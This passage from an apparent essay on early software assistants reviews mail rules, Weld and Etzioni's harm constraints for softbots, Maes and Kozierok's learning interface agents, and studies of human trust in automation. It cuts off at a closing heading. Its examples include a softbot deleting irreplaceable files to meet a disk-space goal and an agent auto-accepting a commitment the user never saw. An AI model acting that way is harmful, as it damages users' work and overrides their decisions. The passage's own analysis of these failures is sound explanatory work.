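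Mackay and colleagues would probably have counted this rule as a success. They recorded each person's rules just after three months of use, which would have been April. Some of their users did revise their rules, and one switched between deleting and moving the messages from a list depending on how busy he was. But he was responding to changes in his own work, which he was almost certain to notice.

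The research head could have made an exception for messages containing the word "power", if she had thought of it. She could also have given each rule an expiry date, so that every six months the assistant asked her whether to keep it and showed her a sample of what it had been filing. She would then have had less to remember, but in this case the assistant would have asked in July, a month too late.

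### Forbidding harmful side effects

All the rules so far specify what to do in a given case. Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, at the University of Washington, were instead working with a software robot, or "softbot", that received a goal from its user and determined for itself which UNIX commands would achieve it. Nobody could check its actions in advance, because nobody had written them down. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) therefore proposed telling the agent what it must not damage and letting it choose any plan within those limits. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not harm a human being, even under orders.

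In their example, a user orders a softbot to bring disk use below 90 per cent. It succeeds by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody has copied to tape. The softbot has done what the user said but ignored something so obvious that the user did not think to say it.

Weld and Etzioni suggested two types of constraint. The stricter one is called "dont-disturb". Let W₀ be the state of the world before the agent starts, and Wⱼ its state after the agent's jth action. A plan with n actions satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every object x and every j from 1 to n:

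if C(x) is true in W₀, then C(x) is true in Wⱼ

For the disk, C(x) could be "x is on tape or x still exists as a file". This is true of every file at the start. Deleting a file that is not on tape would make it false, so no acceptable plan can include that step. The agent does not have to repair anything that was already wrong. If C(x) were "x is private" and one file was public from the start, the agent could leave it public. Such constraints can never contradict each other, because an agent that does nothing satisfies them all.

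Before adding an action to its plan, the agent compares each of the action's effects with each constraint. Suppose it is considering deleting a file called paper.tex, and the comparison reveals a conflict. Weld and Etzioni allow four responses:

- **Disavow:** the agent checks whether the effect was already true at the start, in which case the action makes nothing worse. Here the file exists, so this fails.
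- **Confront:** if the harm occurs only under some condition, the agent makes sure that the condition is false. Deletion removes the file unconditionally, so this fails too.
- **Evade:** the agent adds a step that keeps the constraint true. Copying the file to tape first would do this.
- **Refuse:** the agent leaves the action out and looks for another way to reach the goal.

If every way of freeing space would break the constraint, the agent should refuse the order.

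The milder constraint, "restore", lets the agent change things as long as it changes them back. It applies only to Wₙ, the state at the end of the plan, and it gives way if the user's goal requires the change. For example, an agent searching through compressed mail files may need to expand them, and should compress them again afterwards. The agent first plans how to achieve the goal, then adds the steps that undo its changes. If it cannot undo a change, it leaves it in place and carries on. A dont-disturb constraint, by contrast, takes priority over the user's goal.

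This deals with part of the problem of unfamiliar actions. The user has to name only what she wants to keep, and the agent applies that instruction to plans nobody has seen before, so she does not have to imagine every command that might destroy her work.

She still has to name the condition she wants protected, at the right level of detail. Suppose the research head wants to prevent another accident like the one with the power cut. She could write dont-disturb(C), with C meaning "this message is in my inbox or I have read it". The assistant could then never hide an unread warning, but it could never file an unread newsletter either, and filing newsletters was its purpose. If she makes an exception for mailing lists, the assistant can hide the power-cut warning again. The constraint is either broken or satisfied, so she cannot tell the assistant to accept a small risk of hiding a message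 about a lost umbrella but not one about a power cut. Weld and Etzioni knew that a numerical measure of harm could express such trade-offs. They avoided one because the agent might then have to examine every possible plan to find the best, whereas their own check takes little time for each action.

They also assumed that the agent starts with complete and correct information about the world, that it is the only cause of change, and that its actions have entirely predictable effects. These assumptions are nearly reasonable for one person's files over a few seconds, but badly wrong for invitations, where the harm depends on what the visitor thinks of the refusal and does next.

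The scheme had other gaps, even inside the computer. Some goals use up resources that nobody can restore, and finding the least wasteful plan could again mean examining every plan. Asimov's law also forbids a robot to allow harm through inaction. Weld and Etzioni considered extending their constraints to make an agent protect users from their own mistakes, but they expected users to find this extremely annoying. The agent might tidy up while somebody was still working, or spend all its time looking for dangers. They presented the scheme as "a call to arms" and did not claim it was the right way to represent harm. A year later, Etzioni and Weld still listed safety among the unsolved problems and wrote that without some guarantee, a powerful software agent would be "more dangerous than desirable".

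### What the user gains from being able to read the rules

An advantage of written instructions is that people can read them, test them and predict what they will do. Lai and colleagues made this a principle of Object Lens. They wanted users to be able to see and change every rule easily, and to move work back and forth between the computer and themselves.

Reading works well for a small set of rules. The people in Mackay's study had about 15 each, which they could look through in a few minutes. But rules affect one another. Suppose one rule moves everything from the group's funder to a priority folder, and another deletes anything with "newsletter" in the subject. If the funder announces a deadline in its newsletter, the result depends on which rule runs first. Fifteen rules form 105 pairs, and UCEgo's fifty daemons form 1,225. Most pairs never interact, but the reader does not know which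 ones will. UC's knowledge also took up some 13,000 lines in a specialised notation that its users could not have been expected to follow. Even the people who wrote those lines did not foresee what would happen when somebody repeated a question.

Testing finds some of these faults. A user who receives 30 to 35 messages a day can test the rules on about 700 messages from a month of working days. This would expose the mistake about the sailing list if the sample included a message from that list. Rare faults are harder to find. If one message in 1,000 triggers a fault, and such messages arrive at random, the chance that 700 messages include none of them is 0.999 to the power of 700, or about 50 per cent. Testing on more old mail would not have helped with urgent warnings sent to building-notices, because nobody had yet sent one.

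The research head's predictions are similarly limited, because she can tell what her rule will do with a message she is shown but not which messages will arrive.

The clearest advantage of a written rule is that it is easy to correct when something goes wrong. Once the research head learns about the power cut, she can find the line responsible in a minute, change it and know that the change will last. An agent that had learned the same habit by watching her would have no such line to change.

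People did not rely on rules just because they could read them. The man with 1,100 messages in his inbox had written his own rules and could inspect them whenever he liked, but for months he ran them only on messages he had already skimmed. He changed his mind after a trip, during which one rule collected messages addressed to him personally and another forwarded questions about a conference to its administrator. When he came back and saw what the rules had done, he kept them running.

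## Agents that program themselves by watching the user

Mail rules work only if somebody notices that a rule would help and writes it. Maes and Kozierok wanted the program to do both jobs. They hypothesized that an interface agent could "program itself" if it started with minimal background knowledge and learned the rest from its user. For the first few weeks, the research head would file her own mail and answer her own invitations while the assistant recorded what she did. It would then start to suggest actions, and later take some without asking.

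They require the user's behaviour to be repetitive, because otherwise there is no pattern to learn. The behaviour must also differ from one user to the next, as it does for mail filing but not for UNIX commands.

The repetition also has to show up in the details the agent records. *Experience with Rule Induction and k-Nearest Neighbor Methods for Interface Agents* (Payne, Edwards and Green, 1997) describes a program called UNA that learned from a reader's ratings of articles in internet newsgroups. Using a method close to Maes and Kozierok's, it correctly predicted whether an article would be interesting or dull 51 per cent of the time, about as often as a coin toss would. The program recorded the most frequent words in each article, and articles in the same newsgroup tend to share those words, so they may not have separated the interesting articles from the dull ones even if the reader's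 tastes were perfectly consistent.

### From past cases to a prediction

Maes and Kozierok used memory-based learning, a technique that Craig Stanfill and David Waltz had published in 1986. Every time the user acts, the agent stores the situation together with the action she took. It describes each situation by a fixed list of features, which the programmers chose by hand. When a new message arrives, the agent finds the most similar stored situations and predicts that she will do what she did then.

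The difficult part is deciding what counts as similar. Two senders' names may have nothing in common as text, so the agent compares how the user has treated them. Payne and colleagues give a formula for this, from their own modified version of the technique. The distance between two values i and j of the same feature is

d(i, j) = Σ (pᵢ(c) − pⱼ(c))²

where pᵢ(c) is the share of cases with value i in which the user took action c, and the sum covers every action. Suppose the research head has saved 90 per cent of Ana's messages and deleted the rest, saved 80 per cent of Ben's, and saved only 10 per cent of Carl's. The distance between Ana and Ben is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, and between Ana and Carl it is 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28. The agent therefore treats Ana and Ben as almost the same sender, although it has no other information about either of them.

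The agent also gives each feature a weight, according to how well its value in the new message has predicted the user's actions so far. The sender gets a large weight if she has nearly always put that sender's messages in one folder, and a small weight if she has spread them across many folders. A feature's weight can therefore differ greatly from one message to the next. To find the distance between two situations, the agent multiplies each feature's distance by its weight and adds the results.

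Fleming and Cohen (1998), in *Interactive Interface Agents as Recommender Systems*, work through an awkward case. A user files messages from David Fleming in a folder called David, and messages with the subject "Hockey pool" in a folder called Hockey. Then David Fleming sends a message about the hockey pool. The sender has a weight of 0.90, the subject 0.88, the list of people copied in 0.08, and the date 0.01. The four nearest messages in the agent's memory are these, with the copy list left out because it is the same in all of them:

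| Earlier message | Sender distance | Subject distance | Date distance | Weighted total | Folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Fleming, "Habs" | 0 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.8714 | David |
| David Fleming, "Hi" | 0 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.8892 | David |
| Owen Barnhill, "Hockey pool" | 1 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.9086 | Hockey |
| S. Fillmore, "Hockey pool" | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.9090 | Hockey |

The first total, for example, is (0.88 × 0.98) + (0.01 × 0.90) = 0.8714. The agent then scores each action by adding up 1/d for the nearby examples of that action, where d is the example's distance, so closer examples count for more. The David folder scores 1/0.8714 + 1/0.8892 = 2.272 and the Hockey folder scores 2.201, so the agent predicts David by a narrow margin.

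Maes and Kozierok's agents never turn their examples into general rules. Maes and Kozierok thought the agents might predict better than a calendar assistant at Carnegie Mellon University that generalised in advance, because their method discards no information. Payne and colleagues' results do not support this. They tested two learning programs on 408 mail messages that belonged in 12 mailboxes. The program based on nearest examples chose the right mailbox 57 per cent of the time, and the one that derived rules did so 65 per cent of the time. Payne and colleagues attributed the first program's poor results on a small mailbox to its taking a vote among the ten nearest messages. The MIT calendar agent used only five nearest examples, so this problem might have affected it less. The rule-based program's tests took 30 to 40 times as long as those of the other program.

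### How the agent computes its confidence

A narrow win like the one for the David folder should count for less than a clear one. The agent therefore computes a confidence for each prediction:

confidence = (1 − (dₚ/nₚ) / (dₒ/nₒ)) × nₜ/N

The symbols have these meanings:

- **N** is the number of nearest examples the agent considers, which was five in the calendar agent.
- **dₚ** is the distance to the nearest example of the predicted action.
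- **nₚ** is how many of the N nearest examples have the predicted action and lie within a maximum distance, which was 12.0 in the calendar agent.
- **dₒ** is the distance to the nearest example of any other action.
- **nₒ** is how many of the N nearest examples have another action and lie within the maximum distance, or 1 if there are none.
- **nₜ** is how many of the N nearest examples lie within the maximum distance, whatever the action.

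The first part of the formula is large when the examples supporting the prediction are closer and more numerous than those against it. The second part lowers the confidence when few of the examples are close. The agent treats a negative result as zero.

Two details appear to be reversed in both this paper and the one by Kozierok and Maes. According to both, the result is negative when dₚ/nₚ is less than dₒ/nₒ, but the formula gives a negative result when it is greater. Both also define nₒ as "the minimum of 1 or the number" of examples with another action. Taken literally, nₒ could never be more than 1, and it could be 0, which would mean dividing by zero. Presumably nₒ should be at least 1.

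The hockey message supports this correction. If all four examples are within the maximum distance, each folder has two. With nₒ = 2, the confidence is 1 − (0.8714/2)/(0.9086/2), or about 0.04. Under the literal definition, nₒ would be 1 and the confidence would be 0.52. Fleming and Cohen wrote that the MIT mail agent would have very low confidence in this case, which fits 0.04 but not 0.52.

### The two thresholds

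The user sets two confidence thresholds for each type of action. Above the tell-me threshold, the agent shows her its suggestion, which she can accept or ignore. Above the higher do-it threshold, it acts without asking and adds the action to a report that she can read whenever she likes. Below both, it leaves the matter to her. She can set higher thresholds for actions that are harder to reverse, though choosing sensible values is difficult.

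In the 1993 prototypes, a small cartoon face in the corner of the screen showed what the agent was doing. It looked unsure when the agent's confidence in a prediction was below the tell-me threshold, though the user could still ask to see the prediction. A different expression showed that the agent was acting by itself, but this helped only users who were looking at the screen.

Suppose the research head has set her thresholds for accepting invitations at 0.4 and 0.8. A colleague invites her to a meeting on Tuesday afternoon. Among the five nearest examples are three invitations that she accepted, the closest at a distance of 2, and one that she declined, at a distance of 6. The fifth is too far away to count. The confidence is

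(1 − (2/3)/(6/1)) × 4/5 = 0.71

so the assistant suggests accepting and waits for her answer.

The next invitation is to a regular planning meeting. She accepted all five of the nearest examples, the closest of which is at a distance of 0.5. The nearest invitation that she treated differently is at a distance of 30. That is beyond the maximum, so it does not count as a neighbour, and nₒ takes its minimum value of 1. The confidence is now

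(1 − (0.5/5)/(30/1)) × 5/5 = 0.997

and the assistant accepts without asking her. (The two papers also state that nₜ equals nₚ + nₒ. Here that would make six neighbours out of five and a confidence of about 1.2, so the count of examples within the maximum distance must be what they intended.)

The organiser might add a note to the second invitation saying that anyone who accepts agrees to chair the budget committee for a year. If the assistant records the organiser, topic and time but not the text of notes, it can't distinguish this invitation from the five before it. Its confidence is still 0.997, so it accepts, committing the research head to chair the committee.

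Confidence therefore measures how closely the new case resembles old ones in the features the agent records, and how much those old cases agree. This lets the agent detect some unfamiliar situations. If an invitation is unlike anything in memory, no example will be within the maximum distance and the confidence will be zero. The mail rule that caught messages from the sailing list had no comparable safeguard.

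The confidence formula does not take into account how often earlier predictions with the same value turned out to be right, so a value of 0.71 does not mean a 71% probability that the agent is right. It also leaves out the harm that a mistake would do, which the user can allow for only by adjusting the thresholds. And the agent learns from her past decisions whether or not they were good ones. If she accepted five dull meetings out of politeness and regretted them all, it will accept a sixth with high confidence.

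The formula can also give high confidence after very little experience. If the research head has accepted every invitation so far, the agent has no example of another action and sets the first part of the formula to 1. The second part also reaches 1 once the agent has five examples within the maximum distance. The agent could then accept her sixth invitation by itself with a confidence of 1, the maximum. Maes and Kozierok had expected the second part to keep the confidence low when all the examples showed the same action, because the agent would usually have seen very few examples.

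### Correction, training and forgetting

When the agent gets something wrong, the user can do something else, and the agent stores what she did as a new example. If the agent has already acted, she can find the action in the report and tell the agent not to do it again.

The calendar agent also asks the user why its prediction was wrong. It keeps ratings of how important the user considers each colleague and meeting topic, all starting at a neutral value. Suppose it expected the research head to decline an invitation, but she accepted and gave the organiser as the reason. The agent then raises the organiser's rating by an amount that depends on how much more positive her response was than the one it predicted. Accepting counts as moderately positive, and cancelling another meeting to attend counts as very positive. The new rating affects how the agent describes every later invitation from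 that organiser. She cannot explain to the agent that the organiser's foundation pays for half her group, but she can give him a high rating, which may be enough.

Correcting a learned habit is less certain than changing a written rule. Suppose the research head had never written a rule for building-notices, and the agent had learned to file the list by watching her. It might well have hidden the warning about the power cut too, since the name of the list would have had a large weight. She then moves the warning back to her inbox, and a second one arrives in July. If the agent records something that sets warnings apart, such as a word in the subject line, the first warning might be at a distance of 1 from the new one, and the four nearest ordinary notices at a distance of 5. The inbox scores 1 and the folder scores 4 × 1/5 = 0.8, so the agent correctly predicts that she wants to see the new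 warning.

If the assistant records nothing that distinguishes warnings from umbrella notices, all five examples might be at a distance of 2. The folder then still outscores her correction by 2 to 0.5, but the correction lowers the confidence to (1 − (2/4)/(2/1)) × 5/5 = 0.75. With a do-it threshold of 0.8, the assistant would now ask before filing the message. Since it cannot tell the two apart, it would also ask about lost umbrellas.

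Corrections do not take full effect immediately. The agent can use a new example in its next prediction, but it recalculates the weights only at intervals, such as overnight or during lunch. Predicting an action takes time in proportion to the number of examples in memory, while recalculating the weights takes time in proportion to the square of that number. With 1,000 messages in memory, a prediction takes about a thousand steps and a recalculation takes about a million, which was a lot for a desktop computer in 1993.

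The user can also train the agent on invented examples instead of waiting for real ones. To teach it to save everything from one person in a certain folder, she creates a dummy message, fills in only the sender and drags it to the folder. The agent stores the example with wildcards in the empty fields, which match any value, so she has in effect written a rule without needing a language for it. Maes and Kozierok had not settled how much such an example should count when it conflicts with what the user actually does. Fleming and Cohen proposed keeping instructions of this kind out of the memory of the user's actions, in a separate list of firm rules that the agent would check before doing any calculation and that the user could inspect at any time.

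To limit the size of its memory and keep up with changes in the user's habits, the agent deletes its oldest example whenever the memory is full. How well this works depends on the memory's size. If the research head received 700 messages a month, a memory of 1,000 would cover about six weeks. The assistant would soon forget a project that had ended, but it would also forget how she handled last year's grant reports and have to relearn that each spring. Kozierok and Maes planned to test whether letting old examples fade gradually would work better. They also wanted users to be able to warn the agent that some of their recent behaviour was about to become a poor guide, since university timetables change every term while people's general preferences mostly don't.

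### Explaining an action by past cases

Because the agent keeps its examples, it can use them to explain its suggestions. If the research head asks why it suggested accepting Tuesday's meeting, it can show her similar invitations that she accepted and point out what they have in common with this one. Maes and Kozierok considered this a particular advantage of their technique, because the user does not have to learn an abstract language to understand the explanation. The research head can also quickly spot a bad comparison without understanding the formula, such as when the agent suggests declining an invitation from the funder because she declined three from salesmen.

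Fleming and Cohen wanted explanations to be more general. In their design, the agent would tell the user that she chose the David folder for 95 per cent of messages from David Fleming. This is quicker to read than a set of old messages and gives her a better idea of what the agent will do next time. But it leaves out the other 5 per cent, which may be the cases she cares about. It also summarises her behaviour rather than the agent's calculation, which in the hockey case depended on small differences between weighted distances. An agent could show the general sentence first, then offer the examples to anyone who wanted to check.

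Neither type of explanation can mention a feature that the agent does not record. If the research head asked why the agent had accepted the invitation that made her chair of the budget committee, it would show her five ordinary planning meetings and describe them accurately. She would discover the problem only by reading the invitation herself.

### Seven agents and an invented research group

Kozierok and Maes tested the calendar agent in a simulation to cover several months of scheduling in a short time. They invented a professor, her director, three graduate students and three undergraduates, and gave each person a timetable, preferred meeting times and reasons to meet some of the others. Most of these details came from real people, but Kozierok and Maes changed a few because the real people's preferences were too similar. They then wrote a series of meeting requests and decided how each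 person would respond.

Seven agents received these requests and responses, described by the 32 hand-coded features. Each agent predicted the response to a request before learning what it was. Over time, most of the predictions became correct. The agents' confidence tended to rise for correct predictions and stayed low for almost all incorrect ones. Kozierok and Maes left each agent's first five predictions out of their graphs because these were essentially random.

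Some users were easier to learn from than others. The seventh user had fairly complex and unusual preferences, but repeated examples seem to have compensated for this. Because this user disliked regular weekly meetings, the agent handled many similar but separate requests, which made it easier to identify the features that mattered.

No real users took part in this test. The researchers chose the features and wrote the responses, so the invented people probably based most of their decisions on things the agents could see, whereas a real person might decline a meeting because of something they heard in the corridor. The simulation is good evidence that the algorithm can find regular patterns in a few dozen decisions, and that its confidence can separate right predictions from wrong ones when such patterns exist. It is much weaker evidence about real calendars. Maes and Kozierok expected real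 people's inconsistencies to slow the learning down, and had begun to try the agent in their own office. The simulation also could not show whether anyone would come to trust such an agent, or whether that trust would be justified.

The agents also arranged meetings with one another. The organiser's agent first asked the others when their users were free. Each agent then rated the possible times for its own user, and reported how important that user considered each of the other participants. The organiser's agent chose the time with the highest value of

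Σ (person's rating of the time × total importance that the others give that person)

Suppose a director has a total importance of 300 and a student has 50. The director rates Monday at 80 and Friday at 60, while the student rates Monday at 20 and Friday at 100. Monday scores (300 × 80) + (50 × 20) = 25,000 and Friday scores (300 × 60) + (50 × 100) = 23,000, so they meet on Monday, although the student would much rather have met on Friday. In the simulation, the agents did this twice for the whole group, and everyone could accept the result both times. The second result suited two people less well, but a check by hand found nothing better. Real users might still have objected to the method, since each agent was passing on its user's private opinion of her colleagues.

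### Advice from other users' agents

A learning agent is little help at first, or with anything its user has not yet done. In *Collaborative Interface Agents*, Lashkari, Metral and Maes (1994) proposed that when an agent cannot make a confident prediction, it should describe the situation to other users' agents, each of which can reply with a prediction and a confidence level. The paper calls this "desperation based" communication. A peer can ignore the request, for instance because it is busy or because the agent asking has not been much help in the past.

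An agent also has to learn which peers' advice to trust. For each peer, it keeps a trust value between 0 and 1, an estimate of how likely the peer's prediction is to match what the agent's own user does. After the user acts, the value rises if the peer was right and falls if it was wrong, and it changes more if the peer was confident. The agent keeps separate values for different types of situation, since a peer might predict very well for one mailing list and be useless for everything else.

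An agent can find good advisers without waiting for new messages by sending a peer some old situations and comparing the replies with what its own user did in them. The peer cannot tell these tests from real requests. The agent can also ask the peers it trusts to recommend others.

If the replies conflict, the agent multiplies each peer's confidence by its trust in that peer, adds up the results for each action and picks the action with the highest total. It then takes its confidence in that action from the most confident peer that recommended it. This last step could make the agent overconfident. Suppose one peer, with a trust value of 0.9, recommends filing a message with a confidence of 0.4. Two others, each with a trust value of 0.3, recommend deleting it, with confidences of 0.95 and 0.5. Filing gets 0.36 and deleting gets 0.285 + 0.15 = 0.435. The agent therefore chooses deletion with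 a confidence of 0.95, which could be above the do-it threshold, even though both peers that recommended it have low trust values. Lashkari and colleagues were already looking for better ways to combine trust and confidence.

The experiment in *Collaborative Interface Agents* used the real mail of two graduate students, called Calvin and Hobbes, with about 100 messages each over three days. Hobbes's agent was experienced and Calvin's was new. By itself, Calvin's agent needed about 40 examples before it consistently offered suggestions, even with a tell-me threshold of only 0.1. With help from Hobbes's agent, it could make accurate suggestions with high confidence as soon as Calvin switched it on. The paper reports that its confidence in correct suggestions was always higher than without help.

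Calvin and Hobbes, two students in one research group, are a favourable case for sharing advice between agents. Both filed messages from the same music mailing list in a folder to read later, so Hobbes's agent could give Calvin's agent good advice about that list on the first day. But Hobbes deleted messages addressed to him personally once he had read them, while Calvin filed his. Hobbes's agent would have given wrong advice about those messages, and Calvin's agent would have had to learn to discount it. Maes and Kozierok's second condition was that users should differ, because an agent then needs to learn about each one separately. Advice from other agents helps only where users are alike, so a new agent still has to learn the habits peculiar to its user by itself.

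## Whether gradual learning gives good reason for trust

Maes and Kozierok saw an advantage in a learning agent's slow start, because the user can learn about the agent while it learns about her. They compared the agent to a new personal assistant. The user would see its suggestions improve, find out what it was good at, and hand over more decisions as she came to trust it. Kozierok and Maes added that she could wait to delegate anything until she was confident enough in its predictions. In a 1995 interview preserved in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, Maes said that trust "has to be earned, and that always takes time".

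The argument needs five premises, which Maes and Kozierok did not list separately:

- The agent gets better gradually as it collects examples.
- While it does so, the user sees its predictions and its mistakes.
- From these she forms a correct idea of how it makes decisions.
- She trusts it more when it does well and less when it does badly.
- An agent that has done well in the past will go on doing well.

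If all five premises are true, the user's trust will be calibrated, and she will know which jobs she can safely hand over. Kozierok and Maes concluded from their simulation that learning agents "can be trusted by their users". But the simulation had no users, so it supports only the premise that the agent gets better.

### Whether the agent gets better and stays better

CAP (Calendar Apprentice), a calendar assistant at Carnegie Mellon University, provides better evidence than the simulation because people used it for real appointments. It predicted details such as a meeting's location, duration and day of the week. Kozierok and Maes mention early results from the project in which learning assistants often did better than hand-coded ones. *Experience with a Learning Personal Assistant* (Mitchell et al., 1994) later reported on about five user-years of use, during which CAP learned several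 thousand rules about its users' preferences.

CAP did learn, but its accuracy fell around the start of a new semester, when people's timetables changed, and recovered as CAP collected new examples.

These drops matter more for trust than average accuracy does. Suppose that by April the research head's assistant has correctly predicted 46 of her last 50 responses, so she lets it accept routine invitations on its own. In September her teaching moves from mornings to afternoons. If the assistant does not record her teaching hours, its nearest examples all come from last term and all agree, so it keeps accepting afternoon meetings with high confidence. She now trusts it too much, even though her trust was reasonable in April and she has done nothing careless since.

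The user at least knows when term starts and can take back control from the agent for a few weeks each September, but she gets no notice when a change happens in someone else's office.

A learning agent also tends to make its worst predictions first, as the agents in the simulation did, so a user who gives up in the first week won't see it improve. *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020) reviews research in which early errors reduced people's trust in automation and their use of it. It also cites research finding that people who expect automation to be perfect may stop using it when it falls short.

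The tell-me threshold is a good safeguard against early mistakes, since an agent with few relevant examples will usually make no suggestion. Comparing the agent to a new assistant may also help, because people don't expect a new assistant to be perfect. But the confidence formula can reach its maximum after five similar cases, so an agent could still make a mistake with high confidence in its first week.

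Advice from other users' agents makes a new agent useful sooner but weakens the argument for trusting it, because when an agent learns faster, its user has less time to learn about it. Calvin's agent made confident suggestions on its first day, and he had seen none of the experience they were based on.

An assistant built on a current language model can write a competent reply to an invitation on its first day. Its user gets a gradual introduction only if she or the designer restricts what the assistant may do at first. This kind of introduction might work better than Maes's version in one respect, because an agent that stays the same is easier to get to know than one that changes every week.

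### What the user sees

While the agent only makes suggestions, its user gets unusually good evidence about whether to trust it. For each invitation, she can see what the agent predicted she would do, its confidence level and, if she asks, the past cases it used. She can compare the prediction with her own decision straight away, whereas a manager who delegates a report may wait months to find out whether it was any good.

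Kozierok and Maes planned to help users choose their thresholds by giving them graphs of the agent's past predictions, showing its confidence in each and whether it was right. Suppose the research head's graph shows that the assistant was right in 39 of the 40 cases where its confidence was above 0.8, but in only 30 of the 40 where it was between 0.4 and 0.8. She now knows roughly how accurate the assistant is on her own calendar when its confidence is above or below 0.8, which she could not learn from the formula. The graph would be a far better guide to how much she should trust the assistant than a general impression that it was doing well.

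The graph is reliable only if the record behind it is. Kozierok and Maes's agent treated an accepted suggestion the same as a decision the user had made independently. Suppose the research head is in a hurry and accepts five doubtful suggestions to file a colleague's messages in the Admin folder. The agent stores all five as her own choices. When a sixth message arrives, its five nearest examples were all filed in Admin, so the agent's confidence is close to 1 and it files the message without asking. The agent's record on these messages also looks perfect, because she accepted every suggestion.

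CAP's record raises a similar question, because CAP offered its predictions as defaults that the user could accept or replace. A user who accepts a default of 60 minutes may have wanted an hour, or may not have minded the length. The share of defaults that users accept therefore tends to overstate CAP's accuracy.

A designer could get a fairer measure by sometimes hiding the prediction until the user has decided. This adds very little work for the research head in the first few weeks, when she has to answer each invitation anyway. It adds more later, when she hopes not to see most invitations.

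### Whether the user learns how the agent decides

A user can see many correct predictions without knowing why they were correct. Suppose the research head's assistant has learned to accept invitations from the address of one programme officer at the group's main funder. She notices that it always accepts the funder's invitations and concludes that it has learned how important the funder is. Both explanations fit all 30 invitations so far. She is astonished when the officer retires and the assistant declines an invitation from the successor's new address.

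She could have found this out by testing the assistant on an invented invitation from somebody else at the funder. Maes and Kozierok let users create dummy examples to teach the agent, and such examples could also show what the agent would do before it acted. But she would have to suspect that something needed testing, and after 30 correct predictions in a row she has little reason to.

An explanation based on past cases might help if she looks at it, since five old invitations from the same officer would give her a hint. But people tend to ask for explanations when something has gone wrong, and in this case nothing had.

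CALO is a useful case because it was a working assistant that kept changing as people used it. SRI International led the project, which combined many learning programs into one assistant for office work. In *Toward Establishing Trust in Adaptive Agents*, Glass, McGuinness and Wolverton (2008) studied CALO's test users to find out what affected their trust. One of the eight themes they identified was that users felt CALO was ignoring them when they gave it feedback and saw no effect. Glass and colleagues concluded that giving such agents the ability to explain themselves would address most of the users' concerns about trust.

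The complaint about feedback is a problem for the idea that users learn how an agent works by correcting it. One correction might not outweigh several older examples. A user could therefore correct Maes and Kozierok's agent, see it repeat the mistake and, with nothing on her screen to indicate otherwise, reasonably but wrongly conclude that it does not learn from corrections.

Glass and colleagues studied what users said about trust, so their results do not show that explanations would have made that trust more accurate. An explanation can also make a user comfortable with a decision she ought to question. The research head can test the explanations by reading a few and then trying to predict what her assistant will do with the next invitation.

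People can reasonably rely on many things without understanding them. Most drivers cannot explain how their brakes work, but they don't need to, because they brake in much the same way every day. The main reason the research head needs a correct idea of how her assistant decides is that some cases will be new to both of them, and she cannot rely on its record for those.

### Whether trust follows reliability

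Even with good evidence, a user may trust an agent too much or too little. Bonnie Muir asked in 1987 how people come to trust machines, and argued that they need to calibrate this trust.

Jieun Lee explains that Muir started from theories of trust between people. The sociologist Bernard Barber had described trust as three expectations: that the natural and social order will persist, that other people will be competent in their roles, and that those with a duty to us will put our interests before their own. A patient, for example, expects a surgeon to operate well and not to recommend an operation for the fee. Muir applied all three expectations to machines.

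Muir and Moray tested this account in two experiments, published in 1996. People operated a simulated milk pasteurising plant and could control a pump by hand or leave it to the automatic system. The pumps differed in how well they worked and how well their displays showed what they were doing. After each session, the operators answered questions about how much they trusted the pumps.

The results partly support Maes. The operators' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. They used automation they trusted and took over when they distrusted it. Any sign of incompetence reduced their trust significantly, even if it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. But apart from a few notable exceptions, their trust changed very little with experience, which fits poorly with the theory that trust grows slowly over time.

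Operators who came to distrust one function of a component also trusted its other function less, but their distrust did not spread to a separate component in the same plant. If people treat software in the same way, a few misfiled newsletters could make the research head reluctant to let the same assistant answer invitations. That reluctance would be sensible if both jobs used the same faulty memory, but not if the fault was only in the part that handles mail.

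For *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), John Lee ran four more experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant. In the first, both one-off and continuing faults affected operators' trust over several trials.

Jieun Lee reports that in Lee and Moray's work, trust partly recovered even while a fault continued. The operators may have learned to work around a steady fault. A user might similarly work well with an assistant that always misfiles one mailing list, because she knows where to look.

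John Lee also modelled how much people used the plant's three automatic controllers. Trust, confidence in their own manual skill, and individual bias together accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 per cent of the variation. The biases matched people's general attitudes towards automation, so some of their reliance came from opinions they already held.

Operators could also be slow to hand over control. In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, Lee and Moray (1992) found that very few people switched to automatic control when a disturbance made manual control difficult, even when continuing by hand led to a catastrophic failure. They did switch to manual control when a fault made automatic control impossible. The research head might likewise go on sorting her own mail long after her assistant could do it better.

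How far back people's experience counts is another difficulty. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, explain that Lee and Moray's model used only the current trial and the one before it, because adding earlier trials did not make it fit any better. This does not mean that operators forgot everything else, since trust on the previous trial already reflects what happened before. But older experience fades quickly in such a model. A simplified version, with invented numbers, shows the effect:

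new trust = 0.6 × old trust + 0.4 × result

The result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Starting from zero, trust reaches 0.99 after ten successes and barely rises over the next 990. One failure then lowers it to about 0.6, whether it follows ten successes or a thousand, and five more successes raise it to 0.97. Yet one failure in 11 cases is a much worse sign than one in 1,001. A user whose trust worked like this would respond to recent results and almost ignore the length of the record.

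Trust can also change without any change in reliability. Jieun Lee describes a study of automated driving in which an introduction designed to promote trust led drivers to pay less attention. Trust also affects how much evidence people collect. Muir and Moray found that operators monitored automation less when they trusted it more, so a user who trusts her agent too much is less likely to discover her mistake.

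A designer could compensate by having the agent keep asking about a random tenth of the cases it would otherwise handle alone. If it has high confidence about 500 messages a month, the research head would check about 50. Because the choice is random, her checks would give a fair estimate of its accuracy on all 500.

Pumps differ from mail assistants because operators of a simulated plant usually discover a fault within minutes, whereas a misfiled message can stay hidden for weeks. A more recent experiment comes closer to the research head's position. Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju, in *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), had 248 people use language-model agents for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying by credit card. The agent first wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step in a simulation. The agents worked well when the plan was good and users were suitably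 involved in carrying it out, but users easily trusted plans that only looked plausible. Maes's agents could show their users old cases, but users can come to trust a fluent plan before the agent has any old cases to show.

### From predictability to faith

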